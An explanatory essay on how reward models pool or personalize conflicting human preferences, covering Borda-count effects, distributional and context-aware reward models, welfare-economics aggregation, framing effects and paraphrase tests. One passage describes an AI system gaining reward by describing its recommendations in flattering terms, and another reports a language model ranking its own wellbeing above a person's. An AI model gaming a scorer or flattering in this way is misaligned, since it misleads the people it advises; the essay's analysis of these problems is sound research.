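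| Day | Beats Saturday | Beats Tuesday | Beats Wednesday | Borda count | Fitted score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| Tuesday | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 | 3.8 |
| Wednesday | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Most residents prefer Saturday to Tuesday, and Saturday has the higher average utility, but Tuesday gets the higher score because everyone prefers it to Wednesday. If nobody had been asked about Wednesday, Saturday would have scored higher. A pooled score therefore depends partly on which alternatives are in the data. Real datasets seldom cover all pairs equally, so their scores may not follow the Borda count exactly, but they still depend on which pairs were compared.

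The Borda count also lets voters gain by lying. If the sixty Saturday supporters pretend to prefer Wednesday to Tuesday, Tuesday's count falls to 0.4 and Saturday wins with 0.6. Judges who know how a developer will use their answers could manipulate a reward model in the same way.

Equivalently, the rule replaces each judge's utility for an option with the share of options that the judge likes less, then averages these shares. This reduces the influence of strong preferences. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and his coauthors numbered the options from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options at 0.8 or above were worth twice their number to half the judges and nothing to the rest. The option at 0.9 thus has an average utility of 0.9, but its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as for an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The learned scores closely followed the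 Borda count.

Compression can be useful because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding everything. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every option, as careless mistakes might, the pooled score still normally ranks the options by average utility. Pooling does harm when the hidden differences favor particular options, as income does in the case of the grant.

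### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning trains on the same unlabeled comparisons as an ordinary reward model, but it returns a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a). When a judge prefers a to b, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

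where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An answer that some judges love and others hate gets a large s. The other version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Half its comparisons record which response was more helpful, and half which was less harmful. They pooled the two halves without labeling which criterion each comparison used, so the criterion became hidden context. The models then scored one safe and one harmful response to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

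The distributional models' outputs reflected the hidden context. The first version attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the text itself for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the mixture. To use this information, the researchers scored each response by the first percentile of its predicted utility distribution, which is μ − 2.326s for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For example, a harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.65, while a safe one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.16.

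A range of scores for each answer doesn't record who is at which end. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters when several choices affect the same people. Suppose the council is considering three measures. The first two are each worth 1 to the traders and 0 to the neighbors, and the third is the reverse, so all three have the same range. But adopting the first two gives the traders 2 and the neighbors nothing, while adopting the last two gives each group 1. To see the difference, a designer needs a complete scorer for each group.

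### A set of complete scorers

Bahlous-Boldi and his coauthors learn such a set without labels for who belongs to which group. They treat every comparison in the data as a separate goal and look for scorers that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other scorer gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more. The search works as follows:

1. Start with many random scorers, and put the comparisons in random order.
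2. Keep only the scorers that get the first comparison right, then only those that also get the next one right, and so on. If none of the remaining scorers gets a comparison right, skip it.
3. When one scorer is left, or the comparisons run out, copy a survivor into the next generation. Repeat with new random orders until that generation is full.
4. Change the new scorers slightly at random, and start again.

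Whichever comparison comes first gets priority, so different orders favor different groups. A few of one person's choices are then enough to pick a scorer for that person from the final set.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal, but a Pareto-optimal policy may not be the best for any group. If Ann and Ben judge the same pairs in opposite ways, every scorer matches exactly one of them on each pair. Every scorer is therefore Pareto optimal, including many that match neither person across all pairs. So the method needs a limited class of scorers, few of which can match Ann on one pair and Ben on the next.

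In a grid world where one group wanted the agent to use the top door and the other the bottom door, the search found a good policy for each group, while a baseline served only one. In simulated robot tasks, it found policies that suited people who wanted speed, policies that suited people who wanted slow, safe movement, and compromises between the two. The researchers constructed these groups, which differed in one obvious respect, so less clear-cut disagreements may be harder to separate.

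They also repeated the jailbreak test, fitting only the last layer of an existing reward model:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, scored by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
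| Fixed scores, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Set of scorers, scored by mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Set of scorers, scored by 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary pooled model until the researchers used their output more cautiously. The improvement therefore came from that caution, which was possible because the models gave a range of scores. The set of scorers did better than the pooled model even when the researchers averaged its scores. This is better evidence that separate scores help by themselves, although the training method also differed.

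A cautious rule suits jailbreaks because safety was one of the two hidden criteria, and the test counts the safe response as correct. The same rule applied to the street market would let a few bitter opponents outweigh everyone else.

### Telling the reward model the context

If a designer can find out the context, the reward model can take it into account. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that people agree on as few as 65% of pairwise comparisons, often because the prompt leaves open who is asking and why. A doctor and a patient, for example, may want different answers to the same medical question. Pitis and colleagues propose first working out the context z, then scoring the response for that context.

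Let Δ be the true utility gap between two responses to a prompt x, and Δ_z the gap in context z, with hats for the model's estimates. The error is at most

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|$$

The first sum is the error in judging responses when the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context. In the opening example, suppose the model has both gaps exactly right, +1 and −10, but puts the share of people who prefer A at 80%. It estimates an average gap of −1.2 instead of −3.4. The first sum is 0, and the second is 1 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.2, which equals the error in the estimated average.

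To train models on context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one example, a student requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay with nutritional facts is better if the student is in a nutrition class, and the one on sales is better if the student is in a business competition. Without the context, every model was right about half the time. Given a short description of the student's situation, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 74.9% of the time. Training it on these examples raised that to 96.2%.

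Models without this training often ignored the context. A small Llama 3 model still chose the normally preferred response in 86.5% of pairs on one dataset when told to rate poor responses higher. The specially trained model did so in 29.3% of pairs.

A person's context carries over from one question to the next, so a few choices may reveal it. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo played five invented users and chose between responses. It then read some of each user's choices and wrote a profile for the reward model. The reward model's average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people's profiles may be harder to infer, because here the same model made the choices and inferred the profiles from them.

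### Reward models for individuals

A reward model for individuals takes information about the judge as an extra input, and can otherwise train on the same loss as an ordinary reward model. This information may be a written profile or a list of past questions. In variational preference learning (VPL), a second network produces the extra input by turning a few of the judge's choices into a short list of numbers. VPL also adds a penalty to the loss to keep these numbers from encoding more than necessary.

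*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's list of wishes and another that deliberately avoided them. People rated how well each response met the wishes on a scale from 1 to 5. The responses written to meet the wishes averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and the others about 1.5.

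Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any reward model in any subject area, at 75.94%. But it was given no information about the user, so the figure measures how often a good general judge happens to agree with an individual. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to overlap between personal wishes and common ideas of a good answer. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, which gave the judges another way to identify them. For questions about society and culture, the rejected responses averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the preferred ones.

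Adding the user's past questions to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. The researchers then trained a separate model to list the user's likely wishes from the question and the user's history. Reward models that read this list recovered the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than those given no user information. When given the user's true wishes instead, they were almost perfectly accurate. In terms of the error bound above, nearly all the remaining error comes from guessing the context.

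VPL scored between 58% and 67%, depending on the subject area. It beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model by 6 to 10 points in two areas and trailed it by 1 point in the third. The benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers adapted methods designed to learn from several choices by the same person. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well VPL works for someone with a long record of choices.

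Ma and his coauthors also checked whether a high score on the benchmark predicts better responses. They used six reward models to select a small language model's responses or to train the model. The rank correlation between benchmark score and response quality was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Earlier benchmarks did worse, but with only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

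### Scoring pairs of outcome and person

Welfare economists faced the same problem long before reward models existed. One of their methods is to score a pair (outcome, person), meaning being that person, with that person's tastes, in that outcome. An observer might judge that being Ben with the market is worse than being Ann without it. In the 1950s John Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and therefore ranks outcomes by average utility. Amartya Sen later used such pairs to study what information about people different social choice rules require.

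Suppose an observer gives these scores to three options for the market:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays unchanged | 4 | −6 | 3 | 1 | −6 |
| Opens later | 3 | −1 | 1 | **3** | −1 |
| Closes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The sum favors opening later. A rule that protects the worst-off person favors closing. Majority votes between pairs of options favor leaving the market unchanged, because Ann and Cara both prefer that to each alternative. The Borda count gives the same result as the majority votes here, so an ordinary reward model would too.

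Each rule needs different information. A majority vote requires only each person's ranking of the options. To find the worst-off person, we have to compare how well off different people are, and to add up the scores, we have to compare Ben's losses with Ann's gains. Pairwise choices supply only the rankings, because Ben never chooses between his situation and Ann's.

Somebody else has to make these comparisons, and two observers may make them differently. If a developer pools their judgments, the observer's identity becomes hidden context. The pairs also give only one number for Cara's whole situation, so they don't show how much of that number comes from her pleasure at Ben's displeasure.

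### When people also disagree about the facts

One of Harsanyi's arguments for adding up utilities doesn't use an impartial observer. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles fit expected utility theory, and that society's do too. He also assumed that society respects unanimity, meaning that it is indifferent when everyone is and prefers an option when some people prefer it and nobody objects. He proved that society's utility must then be a sum of individual utilities, each on a suitable scale.

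This could help someone combine separate reward scores, but Harsanyi assumed that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose the council proposes a new site. If trade grows there, Ann gains 5 and Ben loses 8. If it shrinks, Ann loses 8 and Ben gains 5. Ann is 90% sure that trade will grow, and Ben is 90% sure that it will shrink, so each expects to gain 3.7 and votes for the move. Yet their combined utility changes by −3 in either case, so anyone who adds up utilities using a single set of probabilities must reject a plan that both of them want.

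Broome examines the theorem in Jeffrey's framework, where every preference depends on beliefs. Recall that a proposition's desirability is ν/P, where P is its probability. Broome sets ν to 0 for a proposition that is certain to be true. He then shows that under weak assumptions, society's ν is a weighted sum of the individuals':

$$\nu_{\text{society}}(X) = \sum_i e_i\, \nu_i(X), \qquad e_i > 0$$

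If everyone shares the same P, dividing by it turns this into a sum of desirabilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. If they don't, there is no common number to divide by. Broome's proof that society and its members must in fact share probabilities takes two strong further assumptions:

- **Independence:** for any proposition and any person, there is another proposition that is just as good or bad for that person and leaves everyone else indifferent.
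- **Unboundedness:** each person's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

Independence requires, for example, that something be as bad for Ann as a nuclear war but of no concern to anyone else. Broome finds this implausible, and thinks it would be a large coincidence if everyone's preferences were unbounded. He gives counterexamples in which only one of the two assumptions holds. In these, society's preferences are consistent and respect unanimity, but don't come from adding up utilities.

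In Jeffrey's theory, different probabilities and desirabilities can represent the same preferences. Broome expected this freedom to make a suitable sum easier to find, but it makes the theorem harder to prove. He suspects that other versions of the theorem may work only because they require preferences over impossible gambles.

One response is to count people's preferences only for final outcomes and use society's own probabilities for the rest, but Jeffrey's theory has no final outcomes. Broome has more faith in a version about what is *good* for each person, judged with one set of probabilities for everyone, and this version needs only a weak assumption. To apply it to a reward model, the designer would estimate what each person stands to gain or lose and supply the forecast separately, and would no longer be combining people's preferences as they express them.

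### Judging other people's apples by one's own taste

An observer who can't see how much others value something may fall back on their own valuation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave this habit to simulated agents. Each agent i learns a model f_i of its own reward and applies it to what it sees another agent j observe and do:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

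Here o_j and o′_j are what j observes before and after taking action a_j. The estimate is then an input to a social preference, such as a wish for others to do well or a dislike of unequal rewards.

In the game *Clean Up*, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Purely selfish agents rarely clean. When all agents valued apples equally, those that estimated one another's rewards learned to cooperate. In the most equal group, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and earned a reward of about 270. A group of benevolent agents with access to everyone's true rewards produced more apples in total, but its poorest member earned nothing.

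The researchers then made apples worth 2 to two of the agents and 1 to the other three. Moving an apple from an agent that values it at 1 to one that values it at 2 raises the total reward by 1. A third agent that estimates both agents' rewards using its own value for apples calculates no gain, so it can't tell which of them values apples more.

This blindness made no visible difference. Whether agents estimated rewards or saw the true ones, the two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned about twice as much. Agents that estimated rewards still shared more evenly. Under the dislike of inequality, for example, the poorest earned 224, compared with 117 when agents saw the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues therefore leave open whether judging others by one's own values misleads an agent. Testing this would require agents that act on differences in value when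 they can see them. A stronger dislike of being ahead might make agents do so.

### What would show that separate scores are better

Sometimes people don't need a joint decision. A chatbot can write one answer for a doctor and another for a patient, so a personalized model only has to predict each person's preference better than a pooled one does. But the council can't both keep and close the market. Even with a perfect score for every resident, it needs a rule for combining the scores, and that rule may discard the extra information. In the opening example, a majority vote based on separate scores favors A, just as the pooled score does. Only a rule that uses how strong each preference is, such as adding up the strengths, favors B.

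An experiment on joint decisions would have to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the rule for combining them. Researchers could train a pooled model and a set of individual models on the same judgments, then combine the individual scores in two ways, by Borda count and by sum. If the Borda version beats the pooled model, the individual models must be predicting people better. If the sum beats the Borda version, the gain comes from accounting for how strong people's preferences are.

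The researchers would also need to measure how each decision affected each person without relying on the training comparisons. They could ask residents what they would give up to get their way, or ask a year later how satisfied they are. They would have to choose the standard of success in advance, because the average result across people and the result for the worst-off person can favor different methods. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions.

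Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would reject the standard itself. They argue that a total of people's expressed preferences may not track their welfare or what they could accept on reflection, and that the people affected should instead agree on norms for each AI system's role. Ann and Ben, for example, might agree that the council's adviser must report noise complaints accurately, although they disagree about the market. Such norms could settle much of the adviser's conduct without comparing anyone's utilities. But if the council asks for a recommendation, the norms must also determine how much Ben's sleep counts against Ann's shopping, and they may disagree about that too.

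A fair test would also tell the judges how their answers will be used. When a rule counts the strength of preferences, people gain by overstating them. If Ben reports his loss from the market as 60 when it is 6, he can win almost any vote decided by adding up the scores. Separate scores that work well with honest judges might therefore do worse than a pooled score once everyone knows the rule.

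## Whether two descriptions of one outcome should get one score

One person can have conflicting reactions to the same outcome, just as different people can. In Byrnes's *Valence series: Introduction* (2023), a reluctant gym-goer likes the thought of keeping a New Year's resolution but dislikes the thought of a loud, cold, smelly room, though both thoughts are about the same trip to the gym. The trip itself has no score because valence is a property of thoughts, and each of these thoughts has its own definite score.

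A chatbot that gives advice can describe a trip to the gym either way. If a reward model scores the two descriptions differently, training will affect how the chatbot talks about the gym as well as whether it recommends going.

Descriptions also affect what people think about next. Brains tend to drop thoughts with negative valence, so a trader who hates the thought "the market closes" may avoid working out how to prevent it. *Valence & Normativity* suggests that it can help to turn such a thought around. "The market survives" expresses the same aim and is easier to keep in mind. Thinking for longer can change a first reaction, but on this theory it does so only by adding more thoughts, each with its own snap assessment.

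A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of those told that 400 people would die under that plan, 22% preferred it to the same gamble.

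It is hard to be sure that two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the framing effect disappeared when the wording made the numbers exact. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin found in 2016 that the effect persisted despite attempts to remove such ambiguities.

### Sets of worlds and structures of concepts

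Whether two descriptions should score alike depends partly on what a proposition is. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this definition, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so a function that scores propositions has to give them the same score.

The main alternative is that a proposition is a structure built from concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes this as a standard view. On this view, two propositions can be true in the same worlds but differ because they contain different concepts.

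| Pair of descriptions | True in the same worlds? | Same concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| "The market stays", in English and in French | Yes | Yes |
| "The market has 391 stalls" and "The market has 17 × 23 stalls" | Yes | No |
| "I go to the gym" and "I go to the loud gym" | No, because the gym may be quiet | No |

The set-of-worlds account allows for more mixed feelings than it seems to. Suppose Ann thinks the gym has an 80% chance of being loud. A visit is worth 1 to her if it is loud and 6 if it is quiet. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, "I go to the gym" is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and "I go to the loud gym" is worth 1. The scores differ because the second description rules out a quiet gym. Once Ann is at the door and can hear the music, both are worth 1. If she still likes one thought better than the other, she is making a mistake on this account.

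The averaging rule also gives the same result however we divide up the possibilities, a property that Bradley and Stefánsson call partition invariance. Suppose Ann thinks about crowds instead of noise. She thinks the gym is equally likely to be crowded or empty, with a 90% chance of being loud if it's crowded and 70% if it's empty. A crowded gym is then worth 1.5 to her and an empty one 2.5, so the visit is again worth 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2. Savage's theory guarantees this only when the descriptions of outcomes meet its demanding conditions.

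The weakness of the set-of-worlds account is that it assumes perfect logic. Ann may want exactly 391 stalls but be unsure about a plan for 17 × 23 of them because she hasn't done the multiplication, yet the account has to treat her as having one attitude to one proposition. A reward model also has limited computation, so it can't be guaranteed to recognize every equivalence, and some in mathematics take years to prove. A learned scorer can therefore get closer to giving equivalent descriptions the same score, but can't fully meet that standard.

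If propositions are structures of concepts, Ann's two attitudes to the stalls are attitudes to two propositions. She may also still like "I keep my resolution" and dislike "I enter a loud room" when she knows she is about to do both. This view describes people more accurately, but it still doesn't allow a score to depend on words alone, because an accurate French translation contains the same concepts as the English original.

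Language models may not meet even this weaker condition. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome. It also handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Chalmers suggests that if a model's answer varies with the prompt, the model has no stable belief, and perhaps only something like a belief relative to a context.

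### What a preference cycle costs

A function that scores each description separately can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose Ann can spend the evening at the gym, at home or in a café, and each comparison brings different descriptions to mind:

| Choice | Descriptions and scores | Ann picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gym or home | "Keeping my resolution" (4), "another night on the sofa" (−1) | Gym |
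| Home or café | "A quiet evening in" (1), "an overpriced coffee" (−1) | Home |
| Café or gym | "Coffee with friends" (2), "a loud, smelly room" (−2) | Café |

If Ann plans to go to the café, she will pay £1 to stay at home instead. She will then pay another £1 to go to the gym, and another £1 to go to the café, which leaves her with her original plan and £3 less. This can't happen if each evening has a single score, because home would have to score higher than the café, the gym higher than home, and the café higher than the gym.

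Averaging the scores of an option's descriptions removes the cycle, but the result depends on which descriptions are listed. The gym at first gets 1, the café 0.5 and home 0. If Ann adds "a cold room" and "a long bus ride" at −2 each, the gym's average falls to −0.5 and it comes last. The room was always cold and the bus ride always long, so her evening at the gym would be the same as before.

The problem is worse when an AI system writes its own descriptions. If "keeping your resolution" scores 4 and "a loud, smelly room" scores −2, the system can gain 6 points by switching descriptions without changing Ann's evening. Training would reward it for describing whatever it recommends in flattering terms. A cautious designer might make the scorer read the longest accurate description available, which would include both the resolution and the noise. This removes the easy gain, but someone still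 has to decide which facts the description must include.

### When outcomes count as different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers a trip to Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that this is a cycle by claiming that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome.

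If everyone may do this, the rule against cycles excludes nothing. Broome answers that we should treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore has to show that it is rational to care about cowardice of this kind.

Ann can try the same defense. Staying at home breaks her resolution only if she could have gone to the gym, so she might count staying at home as two outcomes. All her choices then fit these scores: 3 for staying at home instead of going to the café, 2 for the café, 1 for the gym, and 0 for staying at home instead of going to the gym. Whether she may do this depends on whether it is rational to mind breaking a resolution, and most people would agree that it is. But the gym now has just one score, and Broome's rule gives no reason to split it in two, because an evening that keeps her resolution in a loud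 room is the same evening whichever fact she thinks about.

A famous puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows how much can turn on the description. Bradley and Stefánsson present a version in which someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
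| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utility function on amounts of money allows both preferences. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same under either option, and on the remaining tickets L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4.

Suppose that winning nothing when £2,400 was certain feels worse than just winning nothing. Let £2,400 be worth 10, £2,500 worth 10.4, nothing worth 0, and nothing with regret worth −5. L1 is then worth 9.98, just below the 10 for L2, while L3 is worth 3.43 and L4 3.40. With these values, the usual choices of L2 over L1 and L3 over L4 make sense. Broome's rule permits treating nothing with regret as a separate outcome if it is rational to care about regret. Savage regarded the usual choices as an error of judgment, and Jeffrey was content with that view.

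Bradley and Stefánsson solve the puzzle differently, by extending Jeffrey's theory to include propositions about what would have happened. In their theory, "I won nothing" and "I won nothing but could have had £2,400 for certain" are different propositions, and an agent may value them differently. The robot needed this wider notion of outcome to obey "you should always be able to return to the start state".

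Broome's rule is hard to apply because a designer has to know which preferences are rational before deciding what the outcomes are. Choices alone can't show which preferences are rational, so applying the rule is partly an ethical judgment.

In *Frame It Again* (2020), José Luis Bermúdez argues that framing effects can be rational. One example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational because each description brings out real reasons and emotions that the other hides, and no single description captures them all.

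A follower of Broome can agree that both sets of reasons matter and insist that Agamemnon should weigh them together. Bermúdez's reply is strongest where nobody knows how to weigh them. It also applies only to someone who knows both descriptions and takes each seriously. In the disease experiment, people typically see only one description, so the reply gives little support to a reward model whose score depends on which description it receives. Agamemnon also still has to act. Similarly, a designer who accepts conflicting scores for one act needs a further procedure for choosing, and that procedure will in effect rank the act as a whole.

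### Values in the way a mind divides up possibilities

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that the way human beings divide up possibilities is part of what they value, whereas the discussion above treats the two as separate. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha sees no value in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would.

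Aronowitz compares Masha with a robot that navigates hedge mazes. Its designer first decides what to reward, then picks the simplest map that lets the robot do well. The map therefore depends on the robot's goal. A robot that trims the hedges would need to record their height, while one that only finds the exit could ignore it. Anyone who knew the reward and the robot's circumstances could work out which map to use, so the map adds nothing to the robot's values.

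Human divisions come from habit, language and values that people no longer hold, as well as from current goals. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions contain information about values that we can't recover from a person's current rewards. She counts this information as part of people's valuing because it has intelligible causes and influences what they do.

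On her view, Masha is ambivalent and could resolve this by changing either her habits of thought or her explicit values. The usual view is that only the habit is out of date. The evidence about events and language shows that people's divisions have many sources, but it doesn't settle whether an old division is a value or just a habit. One test would be whether Masha resists giving up the question "meat or dairy?" once someone points it out. If she drops it at once and feels no loss, it was probably a habit.

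Partition invariance explains why Aronowitz doesn't apply the argument to ideal agents. An agent that follows Jeffrey's rule perfectly gets the same answer from every division. A reward model with a fixed list of features or rubric items is much more like Masha. If the council's rubric has items for trade, cleanliness and cost but none for noise, no choice of weights can make the score reflect what Ben loses, so whoever wrote the rubric has already decided, perhaps without noticing, that his loss won't count.

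### Utilities fitted to short sentences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and called each one an outcome. They showed a model two of these sentences at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

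The researchers then fitted a mean and a spread for each sentence's utility, using the same formula as the mean-and-deviation version of distributional preference learning. If these utilities predict choices left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to those of an agent with a utility function.

Across 23 models, the fit improved with scale. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple classifiers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models.

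Some of the utilities were disturbing. To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of a good X, such as N lives saved in one country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned one Japanese life about the same value as ten American lives, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The researchers also checked whether the utilities depended on wording. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They rephrased the question, relabeled the options, and placed the question after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the utilities don't come from a preference for the option labeled "A" or from English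 spelling.

But none of these changes describes an outcome using different concepts. A translation of "You go to the gym" is still about going to the gym. The checks are like the first row of the table of propositions above, while the gym example and the disease experiment raise the problem shown in the later rows.

A high correlation can also hide many reversals between similar outcomes, because the extremes are easy to order correctly in a list that runs from a free kayak to an asteroid strike. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each rewording shifts every utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings would have a correlation of about 0.92, but two outcomes with true utilities 0.2 apart would be in the wrong order about 32% of the time.

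The exchange rates are especially sensitive to small shifts. If the curves for two groups X and Y have the same slope a, then one life in Y is worth

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

lives in X. If a is 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 in b produces a rate of ten to one. A slight preference for the way one sentence sounds could look like a shocking judgment about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly. They take this as a sign that the method finds values that direct questions miss. It could equally mean that the answer depends on the question.

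The prompt also calls the options "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as news. Hearing that doctors saved ten people in a country with poor hospitals may be better news than hearing the same about a country where such rescues are routine. A preference for that news wouldn't show that the model values one country's people more. Because the choice is forced, a model can answer "equally good" only by being inconsistent when the order of the options changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied how researchers measure the cultural values of language models and found related problems, including that the preferences of leading models varied a great deal with the format of the question.

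*Utility Engineering* compared the utility of a broad event, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, with the probability-weighted average utility of wins by the individual candidates. The two should agree if a model scores what the sentences are about, as they do under Jeffrey's averaging rule, but there is no particular reason for them to agree if it scores words. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This is the best evidence in the paper that the utilities track something beyond wording, although a pleasant or unpleasant associated word, such as a party's name, could affect both sides of the comparison alike.

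### Paraphrase tests for reward models

Mazeika and colleagues studied the preferences of language models, which differ from the scores a reward model gives their answers. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models directly by taking pairs of responses from an existing benchmark and changing the text in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing. Even small changes substantially lowered the accuracy of leading reward models, in some cases to well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random noise would only push accuracy toward 50%, so in those cases the changes must have systematically shifted scores toward the worse response.

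The researchers then trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the usual loss,

$$\lambda\,\bigl(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\bigr)^2$$

where y′ is a paraphrase of the response y and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training for similar scores cut the loss of accuracy by roughly half on one difficult part of the benchmark. It also helped with kinds of changes other than paraphrasing, which suggests that the models hadn't just learned to recognize paraphrases. When the researchers used these reward models to improve a language model's answers, the answers beat those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

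Even a perfect scorer of outcomes wouldn't give every paraphrase the same score, because wording can affect the outcome. If Ann understands one version of the council's advice but misreads the other, they lead to different outcomes. A paraphrase may also change the facts by accident, as when "about 40 stalls" becomes "40 stalls", and the penalty would then teach the model to ignore a real difference. These exceptions can explain small gaps between the scores of paraphrases, but not accuracy below chance.

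### A test that separates outcomes from wordings

A better test would vary the outcome and the wording independently. Suppose every prompt states the same background facts: the market is noisy, it is the only one in town, and the council will either keep it or close it. The researchers could then use four descriptions:

| | Pleasant wording | Unpleasant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **The market stays** | "The town saves its market" | "The town is stuck with the noise" |
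| **The market closes** | "The square is peaceful at last" | "The town loses its only market" |

A model that scores outcomes would give both descriptions in a row the same score, and would usually give the two rows different scores. If the model scores wordings instead, the left-hand column would get high scores and the right-hand column low ones. The researchers could use many outcomes, with several descriptions of each, to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the outcomes. They should also repeat identical prompts to measure how much of the variation is noise.

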